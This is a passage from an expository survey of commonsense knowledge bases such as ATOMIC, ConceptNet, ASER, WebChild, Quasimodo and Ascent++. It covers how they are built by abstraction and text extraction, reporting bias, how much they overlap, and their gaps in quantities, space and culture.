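(root beer, IsA, beverage)
(PersonX drinks [beverage], xNeed, buy it)
(PersonX drinks root beer, xNeed, buy it)
```

The first line is taxonomic knowledge, the second is inferential knowledge, and the third is a likely conclusion from the two. The IsA links that Hwang and colleagues left out of ATOMIC 2020 make it possible to apply an inference about one drink to another.

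In the earlier example of Lassie, a program inherits furriness downwards, from mammals to dogs. Abstract ATOMIC first has to generalise upwards, from particular drinks to beverages, which is riskier because a fact about tea may not be true of other drinks. The choice of concept also matters, since "sugary beverage" is more useful than "beverage" for predicting a soft drink's effect on someone's weight. Unlike a strict tree, Probase allows one thing to have several such parents.

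Crowd workers judged a sample of both kinds of generalisation. They accepted 44 percent of the event abstractions on which they clearly agreed with one another. They then judged inferences for some of the accepted events and approved 81 percent of those with clear agreement. Choosing a suitable broader concept therefore seems harder than finding inferences that fit it, although these figures exclude borderline cases.

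He et al. trained models on these judgements and applied the models to the rest of ATOMIC. This produced about 70,000 abstract events and 2.95 million abstract triples, more than three times as many triples as in ATOMIC. But the team checked 100 of the triples by hand, and only 71 were valid.

Many of the errors are inferences that remain too specific. For example, "PersonX calls [health professional]" combines calls to doctors, dentists and vets. The filter correctly removed the intention of having one's teeth cleaned, but kept the wish for a filling. For this event, He and colleagues inspected 115 inferences that the filter accepted and 31 that it rejected. About 17 of the accepted inferences were too specific, compared with 7 of the rejected ones, so the filter missed more of these errors than it removed.

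Whether an inference generalises also depends on why it is true. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of what people infer to be typical, uses a language model to check whether one statement entails another. If Mary invites Linda to her party, it follows that Mary is having a party, but not that Linda accepts. ATOMIC has no label to distinguish the first inference, which applies to every such invitation, from the second, which depends on the guest.

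Several projects extended Abstract ATOMIC:

- *CAT* (2023) combined abstraction with its reverse, finding specific examples of a concept, and learned from unlabelled data as well as from the workers' judgements.
- *AbsPyramid* (2023) collected 221,000 entries that replace a noun, a verb or a whole event with a broader concept. These entries form a taxonomy of events and do not predict causes or effects.
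- *CANDLE* (2024) had language models both generalise ATOMIC's events and find new examples, and used another model to filter the results. It produced six million entries.

In *Abstract Event Causal Rules*, Zheng, Chen and Wang (2026) criticise earlier resources, including ATOMIC and GLUCOSE, for generalising each event separately. Heavy rainfall can cause a flash flood, but generalising "heavy rainfall" to "weather condition" loses the causal link. The criticism seems unfair to GLUCOSE, whose workers wrote both halves of each rule together.

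Zheng and colleagues generalise the cause and the effect as a pair. Language models first discard implausible pairs, then propose broader concepts for both events and check that the effect still follows from the cause. Software groups similar results, and a model writes one rule for each group, for example that natural disasters cause property damage. This reduced 32,263 pairs from Wikipedia articles to 733 rules, and 6,875 pairs from news stories to 180.

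Graduate students gave the rules an average of nearly 4.6 out of 5 for reasonableness. In another test, they matched event pairs to rules when the options included a very similar rule. All the students chose the right rule in 76 percent of the Wikipedia cases but only 50 percent of the news cases, so some of the news rules may be almost duplicates. The rules mostly concern conflicts, disasters and other public events, not everyday life. According to Zheng and colleagues, *ACCESS* (2025) links hundreds of generalised everyday events in a causal graph.

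Two other recent graphs are much larger than these sets of rules. *Causals* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), built from news reports, has 369,184 nodes and 1,272,418 edges. It separates observations from claims about what caused them and links both to their sources, so a program can trace a causal claim to its source. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) puts things, events and general concepts into the same graphs, which together have more than 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion edges. Language models extracted its statements from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and web pages, and devised the general concepts, so nobody had to choose a taxonomy in advance.

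## Can commonsense knowledge be extracted from text?

Programs can extract millions of commonsense statements from text in days, but the results are skewed towards what people consider worth writing down. The main attraction of extraction is that it saves human work. GLUCOSE's workers needed about two minutes for each pair of a statement and a rule, and at that pace 2 million entries would take nearly 40 person-years. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) report in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* that their program, Ascent++, produced 2 million statements in about three days using 6,400 processor cores. Hand-written resources also contain little about most subjects. In *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019) removed the taxonomic and dictionary links from the English part of ConceptNet,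 which left 214,606 triples, or about five per subject.

### Reporting bias

Extraction programs usually treat a claim as more likely to be true the more often it appears. This can work. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse only 126 times. But Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found that counts can be badly misleading about ordinary life. Knext extracted the claim that people may have eyes nearly a million times, but the same claim about spleens fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. The phrase "was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time".

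Their figures for crashes, in the first three rows below, show how far off an estimate can be. The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Motorcycles | Planes |
|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled in the US, 2006 | 12,401 million | 6,619 million |
| Crashes | 101,474 | 83 |
| Mentions of such crashes in web text | 269,158 | 603,933 |
| Crashes per billion miles | 8,183 | 12.5 |
| Mentions per billion miles | 21,704 | 91,242 |

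A program that used mentions to measure risk would estimate that planes crash about four times as often per mile as motorcycles, when motorcycles actually crash about 650 times as often as planes. The mentions are not limited to American crashes in 2006, but that can hardly explain an error this large. Collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would have the same bias.

People leave out what their listeners already know and, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, they prefer to talk about what is interesting. Some knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, hardly ever appears in text. Writers also mention an object's colour less often if the object has one typical colour, according to *The World of an Octopus* (2021). *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that language models only partly overcome this bias in what people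 write.

Some sentences reveal what their writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, because "but" marks the outcome as unexpected. A program can therefore learn what usually happens by looking for sentences that report exceptions.

### Patterns in short phrases

WebChild mainly collects properties of things, such as their shape, taste or size. Its text source is a Google collection of short phrases from the web, with a count of how often each occurs. Tandon, de Melo and Weikum (2017), in *WebChild 2.0*, describe how a phrase becomes a statement:

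1. The program looks for phrases that contain both words of a known fact. Many of these facts come from ConceptNet. If "apple" and "red" belong together, "that apple is red" gives the pattern "x is y".
2. It scores the patterns and keeps the best ones.
3. It applies them to the other phrases, so that "the sun is bright" becomes (sun, hasProperty, bright).
4. It uses WordNet to check that both words are of the right type, and ranks the results.
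5. It works out which meaning of each word fits. A "green plant" could be a leafy one or an environmentally friendly factory.

In the last step, the program links similar words and meanings in a graph and spreads labels outwards from known examples. This lets it learn that "crisp" describes temperature when it means pleasantly cold, but not in its other senses.

The score in the second step penalises patterns that match too many different relations:

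$$\varphi(r,p)=\sum_{r' \neq r}\left[\frac{|S(r,p)|}{|S(r)|}-\bigl(1-\text{sim}(r,r')\bigr)\frac{|S(r',p)|}{|S(r')|}\right]$$

S(r) is the set of known facts for relation r, S(r, p) is the subset that pattern p matches, and sim measures how similar two relations are. As an invented example, suppose the only relations are taste and shape, with a similarity of zero. If "x tastes y" matches 30 percent of the taste facts and none of the shape facts, it scores 0.3 for taste. If "x and y" matches 30 percent of both, it scores zero. The program combines this score with a reward for matching many different known facts.

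The first version of WebChild, from 2014, had more than four million statements and an accuracy above 80 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, which hosts the data. WebChild 2.0 has more than 18 million statements, including comparisons, parts of objects and human activities. Romero and colleagues criticise WebChild for collecting properties that are possible instead of typical. For example, WebChild describes engineers as "conservative", "cool" and "vital".

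### Questions that take facts for granted

Someone who asks why cats purr assumes that cats purr. Romero and colleagues built Quasimodo from such questions, collected from search engines and four forums, including Reddit and Quora. Search companies keep their query logs private, so the team typed openings such as "why do cats" into Google and Bing and saved the suggested endings. They then tried "why do cats a", "why do cats b" and so on. Google's suggestions contributed to about three quarters of the candidate triples.

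Simple rules turn each question into a statement, so "why are chimpanzees endangered" becomes "chimpanzees are endangered". Other software splits the statement into a triple of subject, predicate and object. A cleaning step makes subjects singular and moves words such as "often" and "not" into separate labels. This left about 2.3 million triples.

The program then looks for each triple in other sources, including Wikipedia, Google Books and image captions, and combines the results into a plausibility score, π. The team trained this step on 700 triples that they had labelled by hand, but its precision was only 61 percent. They therefore used π to rank triples, not to delete them. They also calculated two other scores for a triple with subject s, predicate p and object o:

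$$\tau=\frac{\pi(s,p,o)}{\sum_{p',o'}\pi(s,p',o')} \qquad \sigma=\frac{\pi(s,p,o)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(s',p,o)}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "elephants have trunks" and "elephants drink water" both have a π of 0.8, and that the scores of all statements about elephants add up to 20. Then τ is 0.8/20 = 0.04 for both. If the scores for everything that has a trunk add up to 1 and those for everything that drinks water add up to 40, σ is 0.8/1 = 0.8 for the trunk and 0.8/40 = 0.02 for the water. A high σ therefore indicates a property that distinguishes elephants from other things.

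Romero and colleagues call τ typicality, but it doesn't estimate how common a property is, such as what share of elephants have trunks. The τ values for one subject add up to 1, so if many properties are listed for an animal, most of them must score low, even if every animal of that kind has them.

The first version of Quasimodo had 2.26 million triples about 80,145 subjects, and a version from February 2021 had 6.28 million. In a test on common animals and occupations, crowd workers rated the triples with the highest typicality scores (τ) almost as highly as ConceptNet's and clearly higher than WebChild's. But questions also have a reporting bias, since people tend to ask about what surprises them. Nguyen and colleagues found that the search suggestions for "elephants eat" included "plastic" and "poop".

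### Statements with a time, place or purpose

A plain triple has no place for details such as time, so it can't record that elephants bathe in rivers only during the day. Ascent++ can attach such details to a triple, and Nguyen and colleagues call them facets. From "elephants use their trunks to pick up objects", it extracts the triple (elephants, use, their trunks) with picking up objects as the purpose. It also has separate entries for narrower subjects, such as circus elephants.

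An earlier version, Ascent, used up to 500 search results for each subject. This worked well for elephants but not for universities, because most pages about universities concern a particular one. Ascent++ instead processes a general collection of 365 million English web pages in four stages:

1. It parses every sentence and looks for the subject, object and facets of each verb. This produced about 8 billion statements.
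2. For each of some 10,000 subjects, it keeps only pages that resemble the subject's Wikipedia article, which separates passenger buses from the buses in computers. It then drops statements that occur fewer than three times, leaving 15 million distinct triples.
3. It merges paraphrases such as "eats grass" and "feeds on grass", leaving 7.5 million.
4. It converts these to ConceptNet's relations, removes those that a language model rates as very improbable, and keeps at most 1,000 per subject. About 2 million remain.

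The program gives each statement a saliency score, based on how often it occurs, and a typicality score:

$$\text{typicality}=0.324\,m+0.428\,f+0.088\,n$$

Here m depends on words such as "always" (1.0) or "rarely" (0.1) and is 0.5 if there are none. The frequency f ranges from 0 to 1, and n is 1 if the source sentences are emotionally neutral and 0 otherwise. The first and last terms are meant to counteract reporting bias, but frequency still has the largest weight. A sensational claim with a frequency of 1 and no such words scores 0.59, while a neutral claim with "usually" (0.8) and a frequency of 0.2 scores only 0.43, though it may well be more typical.

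Nguyen and colleagues compared their results with other resources. Crowd workers judged 500 triples about well-known subjects from each resource and accepted those that were at least sometimes true. They also judged whether they would mention a resource's top-ranked statements to a child. To measure coverage, the team counted how many of 22,600 human-written sentences about everyday concepts had a close match in each resource.

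| Resource | Triples | Accepted as true | Worth mentioning | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet (the part they compared) | 0.5 million | 96.0% | 79.2% | 5.5% |
| Ascent | 8.6 million | 79.2% | 60.0% | 17.1% |
| Ascent++ | 2.0 million | 88.4% | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| Quasimodo (larger version) | 6.3 million | 67.8% | 38.8% | 21.9% |

Ascent++ has about four times as many triples as this part of ConceptNet and about three times the coverage, but somewhat lower accuracy. Coverage is low for every resource partly because the strict matching can miss paraphrases. A statement can also be true without being useful. For example, one of the top facts about elephants in TupleKB, a collection of school science facts extracted from the web, is that they have skin cells. TupleKB scored 92 percent for truth but only 36 percent for being worth mentioning.

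### Events and the words that connect them

WebChild 2.0 also contains activities from film and television scripts and novels, along with what people do before and after each one. Tandon and colleagues report 964,758 activities. In a sample of 100, the previous activity was correct in 84 percent of cases and the next in 85 percent. ConceptNet did better, at 92 and 91 percent, but it had only 4,757 activities.

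ASER ("activities, states, events and their relations") is much larger. The first version, in *ASER* (2019), had 194 million events and 64 million relations. In *ASER* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues expanded it to 438.6 million events and 648.5 million relations. They used more than a billion sentences from restaurant reviews, news, Wikipedia, Reddit, film subtitles and books.

To build ASER, software first splits sentences into simple clauses and compares each with 18 grammatical patterns, such as subject, verb and object. A clause that matches becomes an event. Another program, a discourse parser, looks for connecting words such as "because" or "but" and assigns one of 14 relations to the two passages they connect. These relations include Reason, Result, Precedence (one event happens before another) and Contrast. ASER also records which events occur in the same sentence. Each link has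 a weight based on how often it appears.

In one film, a character promises that an army will find someone's boat and adds that, in the meantime, "we could find you suitable accommodations". From this, ASER's software extracts a link between two simultaneous events: the army finds the boat, and "we" find the accommodations. It then generalises the events with Probase, the taxonomy behind Abstract ATOMIC, so that "army" can become "institution". The extraction is correct, but the result is not common sense. ASER uses its weights to rank such one-off links below common ones.

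### Does "then" mean "therefore"?

A Precedence link is weak evidence of a cause. Many people brush their teeth and then go to bed, but brushing doesn't cause them to go to bed. They do both because it is late, and even a high count of the two events in this order would not show that.

"Because" is stronger evidence, since the writer usually names a cause. But the writer is describing one occasion, and may be explaining it because it was unusual. The word can also introduce evidence instead of a cause, as in "they must be home, because the lights are on". ASER defines Reason as one event happening because another does, so if the parser applied that label here, ASER would record that the lights being on causes people to be home.

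ASER includes only links marked by an explicit connecting word, because the parser is much more reliable on these. On two standard tests, the parser scored about 90 out of 100 for explicit links, but only 43 and 34 for links that readers have to infer. This filter probably removes many of the most ordinary causal links, since writers have little need for "because" when the connection is obvious.

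The other filter is frequency. The "core" version of ASER omits events that occur only once, which make up about 88 percent of the total, and has 52.9 million events and 52.3 million relations. Gordon and Van Durme cite an evaluation of Knext that supports such a low threshold. Judges preferred claims that the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetition made little difference. Frequency can also suggest which way a causal relation runs. Zhang and colleagues report that ASER has a causal link from being hungry to eating food, but none in the other direction.

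These filters help the software recover what writers meant, but they don't establish that one event generally causes another. The parser's 90 percent score measures agreement with human labels of the text, and a parser can't determine from one sentence whether the same thing would happen elsewhere. Some uses don't require a cause, however, such as deciding what "it" refers to in "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry". Zhang and colleagues found 18 cases in which the eater was hungry and one in which the thing eaten was, which is enough for a program to choose the fish.

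### From parse patterns to ConceptNet triples

*TransOMCS* (2020) converts this kind of data into ConceptNet's format. It starts with known ConceptNet triples and learns which grammatical or discourse patterns connect each triple's two terms in parsed text. For instance, (dog, CapableOf, bark) could match "the dog barks", where "dog" is the subject of "bark". Applying the same pattern to "the singer sings" would give (singer, CapableOf, sing).

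The result is 18.48 million triples, about a hundred times as many as in the volunteers' original data, though with more errors. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, workers accepted only 51.4 percent of its triples. It had 37 times as many triples as the part of ConceptNet in that comparison, but its coverage, 19.7 percent, was only 3.6 times as high. This may be partly because many of the extra triples are false or concern subjects the test didn't include.

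### Gains and losses for each kind of knowledge

Extraction from general text adds least to taxonomic knowledge, for which good hand-made resources already exist. Romero and colleagues therefore left IsA triples out of Quasimodo's totals. Ascent++ keeps an extracted IsA triple only if its category matches one that ConceptNet already lists for the subject.

Encyclopedic facts are better suited to extraction than commonsense knowledge because reference works state them outright. But repetition is less useful as evidence for facts that change. Gordon and Van Durme point out that long after George Bush left office, a program could still find countless statements that he is president.

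Extraction helps more with properties, uses and abilities. A program can find several times as many of them as volunteers entered, and Ascent++ shows that careful filtering can keep most of the accuracy. The remaining gaps are hard to fill from text because they include facts too obvious for people to write down.

Extracting inferential knowledge from text produces much larger resources. The core version of ASER has about 60 times as many links as ATOMIC, and the full version has about 740 times as many. But ATOMIC's workers answered the same questions about every event, including mundane ones, and some questions asked how other people would feel. Few writers would mention that PersonX put coffee in the filter before making PersonY's coffee. ATOMIC's workers could also write "none" if an event had no motive, whereas a missing link in ASER may only mean that no writer thought the motive worth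 mentioning.

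## How much do the resources overlap, and what does each leave out?

OpenCyc, ConceptNet and ATOMIC have very few statements in common, mainly because they record different kinds of knowledge. The exact overlap is hard to measure because the result depends heavily on how researchers match statements that differ in wording and relations.

### What each resource consists of

Sap and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the relations in OpenCyc are taxonomic, definitional or for formatting text. OpenCyc 4.0 has about 2,039,000 facts, so this would leave about 4,000 of any other kind. The typical facts they print include that an associate's degree in engineering is an associate's degree, and that the left one of a pair of upper lung lobes is a left object.

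ConceptNet is more varied. Hwang and colleagues classed about 90 percent of its 3.4 million English triples as taxonomic or lexical, which leaves roughly 340,000 of other kinds. Sap and colleagues estimated that inferential relations, such as Causes and MotivatedByGoal, make up about 1 percent of the graph.

Ilievski and colleagues give a finer breakdown, sorting the statements of seven sources into the 13 kinds of knowledge listed earlier. The table below shows the number of statements, in thousands, for four of these sources, starting with the kinds most common in ConceptNet. Wikidata is a database of facts edited by volunteers, and the study used only a subset of it chosen as common sense.

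| Kind | ATOMIC | ConceptNet | WebChild | Wikidata subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other relations | – | 1,969 | 291 | 6 |
| Lexical | – | 704 | – | 0.5 |
| Similarity | – | 255 | 343 | 1 |
| Taxonomic | – | 244 | 783 | 73 |
| Temporal | 346 | 71 | 2,135 | 3 |
| Utility | – | 69 | 2,843 | 2 |
| Spatial | – | 28 | 660 | 0.5 |
| Distinctness | – | 22 | – | 7 |
| Desire or goal | 244 | 20 | – | – |
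| Part-whole | – | 19 | 5,752 | 8 |
| Quality | 143 | 9 | 6,510 | 1 |
| Creation | – | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| Comparative | – | – | 813 | – |

(The ATOMIC column adds up to about 733,000, fewer than the 877,108 triples that Sap and colleagues published.)

Only about 7 percent of these statements are taxonomic in the strict sense, although people often describe ConceptNet as mostly taxonomic. About 58 percent are vague links, nearly all of them RelatedTo, and another 21 percent concern the forms and origins of words. Knowledge about events is much scarcer, with 91,000 statements (2.7 percent) about time, causes, desires and goals. That share is higher than Sap and colleagues estimated, probably because this count includes relations such as HasPrerequisite and HasSubevent.

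ATOMIC has nothing in ten of the 13 rows, but it has 12 times as many statements about desires and goals as ConceptNet and roughly five times as many about time and causes. WebChild has the largest counts in most of the rows it covers, but Ilievski and colleagues warn that many of its statements are duplicates or errors.

### How often the same statement appears twice

Ilievski and colleagues also measured how many statements each pair of sources shares. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of shared statements by the number of different statements in the two sources together:

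$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

ConceptNet and WordNet shared 97,946 statements, an overlap score of 2.6 percent. Three quarters of these were taxonomic, and for taxonomic statements alone the score was 15.2 percent, the highest for any kind of knowledge in any pair of resources. But ConceptNet imported WordNet's data, so even this score is poor evidence of whether independent projects record the same facts. ConceptNet and the Wikidata subset shared 2,623 statements, only one of which was temporal.

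The study left ATOMIC out of this test because the team expected its wording to match almost nothing in the other resources. This expectation had some basis, since *CSKG* (2020), which introduced the merged graph behind these counts, could link only a small portion of ATOMIC to ConceptNet.

### The 2019 comparison

Sap and colleagues found 25 percent of ATOMIC's events in ConceptNet and 0.42 percent in OpenCyc. They use "events" for both the 24,313 base events and all 309,515 nodes, so the OpenCyc figure could mean about 100 matches or about 1,300. OpenCyc's notation may also have hidden some matches, because its long terms, built from functions such as "AssociatesDegreeInFn", don't look like English phrases.

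Two resources can contain the same event but record different things about it, so Sap and colleagues also compared whole triples. They first chose the ConceptNet relations closest to each type of inference in ATOMIC.

| Inference in ATOMIC | ConceptNet relations treated as equivalent | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | MotivatedByGoal, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, CausesDesire | 7% |
| Effects | Causes, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent | 6% |
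| Needs | MotivatedByGoal, Entails, HasPrerequisite | 6% |
| Intents | MotivatedByGoal, CausesDesire, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent | 5% |
| Reactions | Causes, HasLastSubevent, HasSubevent | 2% |
| Attributes | HasProperty | 0% |

Sap and colleagues call these mappings "best-effort", and some are very loose. MotivatedByGoal maps to wants, needs and intents, although a need comes before an event and a want comes after it. Such loose mappings probably make the overlap look larger than it is. The zero overlap for attributes was predictable, because HasProperty mostly describes things, such as ice being cold, while ATOMIC's attributes describe a person based on what they have just done.

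### The 2020 comparison

Hwang and colleagues compared four resources: ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020, TransOMCS and a 300,000-triple subset of ConceptNet that leaves out most of the dictionary material. They used two measures. Coverage precision is the share of a source's triples that also occur in a target, and coverage recall is the share of the target's triples that occur in the source. If S and T are the two sets of triples, then

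$$\text{precision}(S,T)=\frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall}(S,T)=\frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Before looking for matches, the team used software that converted the text to lowercase, removed punctuation and common words such as "the", reduced the remaining words to their basic forms, and deleted "PersonX" from the start of phrases. "PersonX eats breakfast" therefore matches "eat breakfast". The team also matched equivalent relations.

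The table gives coverage recall, the percentage of each column's triples that also occur in the row's resource.

| | ATOMIC | ConceptNet subset | TransOMCS | ATOMIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | – | 0.3 | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| ConceptNet subset | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| TransOMCS | 0.0 | 7.6 | – | 1.3 |
| ATOMIC 2020 | 100.1 | 47.8 | 0.4 | – |

The 47.8 in the bottom row means that ATOMIC 2020 contains 47.8 percent of the ConceptNet subset, or about 143,000 of its 300,000 triples. In the other direction, the subset contains only 8.9 percent of ATOMIC 2020. The difference is largely a matter of size, since ATOMIC 2020 has more than four times as many triples. (The impossible 100.1 arises because several triples in ATOMIC 2020 can match a single one in ATOMIC.)

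Hwang and colleagues conclude that ATOMIC 2020 has the widest coverage of the four. But it includes about 172,000 triples taken from ConceptNet, more than the 143,000 matches, so copying could explain all of the overlap. The comparison with ATOMIC has the same problem, because ATOMIC 2020 includes all of ATOMIC.

The figures for the original ATOMIC are more informative because it took nothing from ConceptNet. ATOMIC contains 0.3 percent of the triples in the ConceptNet subset, and the subset contains 0.1 percent of those in ATOMIC. Either percentage amounts to about 900 shared triples.

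This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, which reported 5 to 7 percent for wants, effects, needs and intents. If those percentages are shares of ATOMIC's triples, they imply tens of thousands of matches. However, the 2019 paper doesn't say what they are shares of, and the two studies used different versions of ConceptNet and different mappings. The overlap between ATOMIC and ConceptNet is small by either count, but neither count is precise.

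### Would better matching find much more?

Both studies probably missed overlap between statements that mean the same thing but are worded differently. For example, the software would count no overlap if ConceptNet had "find a new job" and ATOMIC had "search for a new job".

Mostafazadeh and colleagues used a much more lenient method to compare GLUCOSE with ConceptNet and ATOMIC. They reduced each of GLUCOSE's general rules to its two main verbs and looked for any statement in the other resource that linked similar verbs with a roughly equivalent relation. The rule that preparing a dish enables someone to take it to an event becomes "prepare" and "take", so a statement about preparing a speech and taking a bow might count as a match. The results are therefore upper limits. Among GLUCOSE's rules about the causes of an event, 7.8 percent had a match in ATOMIC and 1.2 percent in ConceptNet.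 For rules about effects, the figures were 5.3 and 1.9 percent.

This result matters because it came from a different team. Ronan Le Bras, Chandra Bhagavatula and Yejin Choi, who had helped to build ATOMIC, worked on both of the other studies, and a low overlap supported their argument that ATOMIC was new. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same incentive to show that GLUCOSE was new, but they had no reason to make ConceptNet look poorer than ATOMIC. *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021), which aligns several of these resources, also describes ConceptNet as mainly about entities, with only a small portion about events.

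The largest gap in this work is the omission of full Cyc. Hwang and colleagues left it out because Cycorp had ended its research licence and a commercial one cost more than $1 million. Full Cyc has if-then rules that OpenCyc lacks, so the 0.42 percent for OpenCyc does not show how much of ATOMIC's knowledge full Cyc could supply or derive.

### Six questions about a cup of coffee

The earlier questions about "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" show how the resources complement one another. In the table below, "looked up" marks an answer that Sap and colleagues print from ATOMIC. "Illustrative" marks an invented answer that the resource's relations can express but that may not be in its data.

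| Question | OpenCyc | ConceptNet | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coffee? | A kind of drink (illustrative) | A drink (illustrative) | No relation for this |
| Where would someone find it? | Probably no answer | In a kitchen (illustrative) | No relation for this |
| What does PersonX have to do first? | Probably no answer | Boil water (illustrative) | Put the coffee in the filter (looked up) |
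| Why did PersonX do it? | Probably no answer | To wake up (illustrative) | To be helpful (looked up) |
| How does PersonY feel afterwards? | Probably no answer | No way to specify PersonY | Grateful, appreciative (looked up) |
| What could prevent it? | Probably no answer | An empty coffee tin (illustrative) | No relation for this |

"Probably no answer" is a guess from OpenCyc's overall make-up, since nearly all of its content is taxonomic or definitional.

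ConceptNet and ATOMIC together can address all six questions, but neither can alone. They can also contain different answers to the same question. ConceptNet's reason for making coffee, wanting to wake up, is a good one, but it doesn't explain well why PersonX makes coffee for someone else. ATOMIC's answer is better because the worker who wrote it knew the coffee was for PersonY.

### Quantities, durations and places

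None of these resources would help much with how much coffee to use, how long it takes to brew or where to put the cup. None of the 13 kinds of knowledge covers quantities. WebChild's 813,000 comparisons come closest, but they only rank things, such as a car being faster than a bike. The temporal kind mostly covers order, causes and effects. ATOMIC can record that PersonX puts coffee in the filter before making it, but has no relation for how long this takes.

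Spatial knowledge is scarce and vague. ATOMIC has no relation for it, and spatial statements make up less than 1 percent of ConceptNet. Most of them only place something at or near a location, without specifying whether it is inside, behind or on top of something else.

Combining resources can lose details that one of them had. In Visual Genome, a collection of images with descriptions by crowd workers, one annotation records that food is on a plate. *CSKG* converts this kind of information to ConceptNet's LocatedNear relation, so the merged graph places the food near a plate instead of on it.

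Some gaps come from missing links rather than missing facts. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of barbecues, which ConceptNet places outdoors. A program can't conclude from this that someone might hold one in a park or on a patio, because nothing connects those places to the general idea of an outdoor place.

The same study shows how uneven the coverage of a single topic can be. The merged graph has 2,661 statements about "food" and "eat". Of these, 1,553 are vague links, 319 are temporal and 228 concern desires or goals. None describes how people make food.

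### Rare situations

ATOMIC covers events that were common in stories, blogs and books, so it leaves out unusual ones. In each event, a person, called PersonX, does something. Mostafazadeh and colleagues point out that ATOMIC can't describe events without such a person, or effects on anything other than PersonX and the people around them. For example, a burst pipe that floods a kitchen would fit GLUCOSE's format but not ATOMIC's.

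ASER covers more unusual events but has little evidence about most of them. Zhang and colleagues found that just 26 percent of events occur five times or more, even in the core version, which omits events that occur only once. "I sleep" occurs 18,347 times and "I learn python" 16 times.

Sparse data can also make an odd event look certain. To estimate how likely one event is to follow from another, Zhang and colleagues divide the weight of the link between them by the total weight of all links of the same type from the first event:

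$$P(E_t \mid E_h, T) = \frac{w(E_h, T, E_t)}{\sum_{E'} w(E_h, T, E')}$$

E<sub>h</sub> is the first event, E<sub>t</sub> is the second and T is the type of link. If ASER has only one link of that type, the result is always 1. One published example joins "I order chicken" to "I am a vegan" through the Concession relation, which covers words such as "although". The link has a probability of 1.00, presumably because someone once wrote about making an exception.

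Hwang and colleagues argue that no hand-built graph will cover every situation. ASER suggests that extracting knowledge from text doesn't solve the problem either, at least for situations people seldom write about.

### Whose common sense?

According to ATOMIC, a person who calls the police needs to dial 911. That is correct in the United States, but the usual number in Britain is 999. ConceptNet covers many languages, but most of that material comes from dictionaries, so it includes translations of "wedding" but not information about how weddings differ among speakers of those languages.

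In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) adapted ATOMIC's questions to compare the United States and India. They chose six occasions marked in both countries: births, comings of age, weddings, funerals, birthdays and the new year. Participants named the most important people at one of these events and described what each does, needs and feels. They also estimated the event's length and attendance, which ATOMIC's questionnaires had not covered.

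The researchers collected 77 responses, 38 from India and 39 from the United States. The biggest differences concerned weddings and funerals:

- American participants wrote that a wedding lasts a few hours and has fewer than 100 guests. Indian participants wrote that it lasts several days and has several hundred.
- American participants put a funeral at a few hours, while Indian participants put the rites at 13 days.
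- American participants described a bride as busy with planning and dresses. Indian participants mentioned that she may have to get to know the groom's family, and possibly the groom.
- For a birth, American participants ranked the mother first, then the father and the doctor. Indian participants ranked the father first, then the mother and the family.

Acharya and colleagues collected as few as five responses per occasion in each country, too few for statistical tests. They ran the survey in English, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and treated each country as one culture. The 13-day figure probably reflects Hindu custom, so it wouldn't apply to every family in India. Still, the answers show that a single entry for "PersonX attends a wedding" can't be right everywhere.

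The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, from *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (January 2026), is much larger because a language model generated it. It covers 11 topics, such as food, weddings and daily routines, divided into 65 subtopics, for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Three of its five relations come from ATOMIC, and the other two record what PersonX or other people are likely to want to do next.

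The team had the model GPT-4o build the graph in two stages:

1. For each country and subtopic, the model writes triples that link one action to another.
2. In three further rounds, it fills in the steps between the two actions and adds new actions that follow from the second. If a new action is very similar to one already in the graph, the software uses the existing one.

In ATOMIC, small differences in wording leave most inferences with no links to further ones. Reusing actions helps with this problem, so the team could build chains of actions. They built them in English for all five countries, and again in the local language for the four countries where that isn't English. After they removed duplicates, the graph had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

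Two native speakers per country then judged samples. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers to three questions: whether a statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether a chain of statements was coherent.

| Country and language | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
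| China, Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 73.9 |

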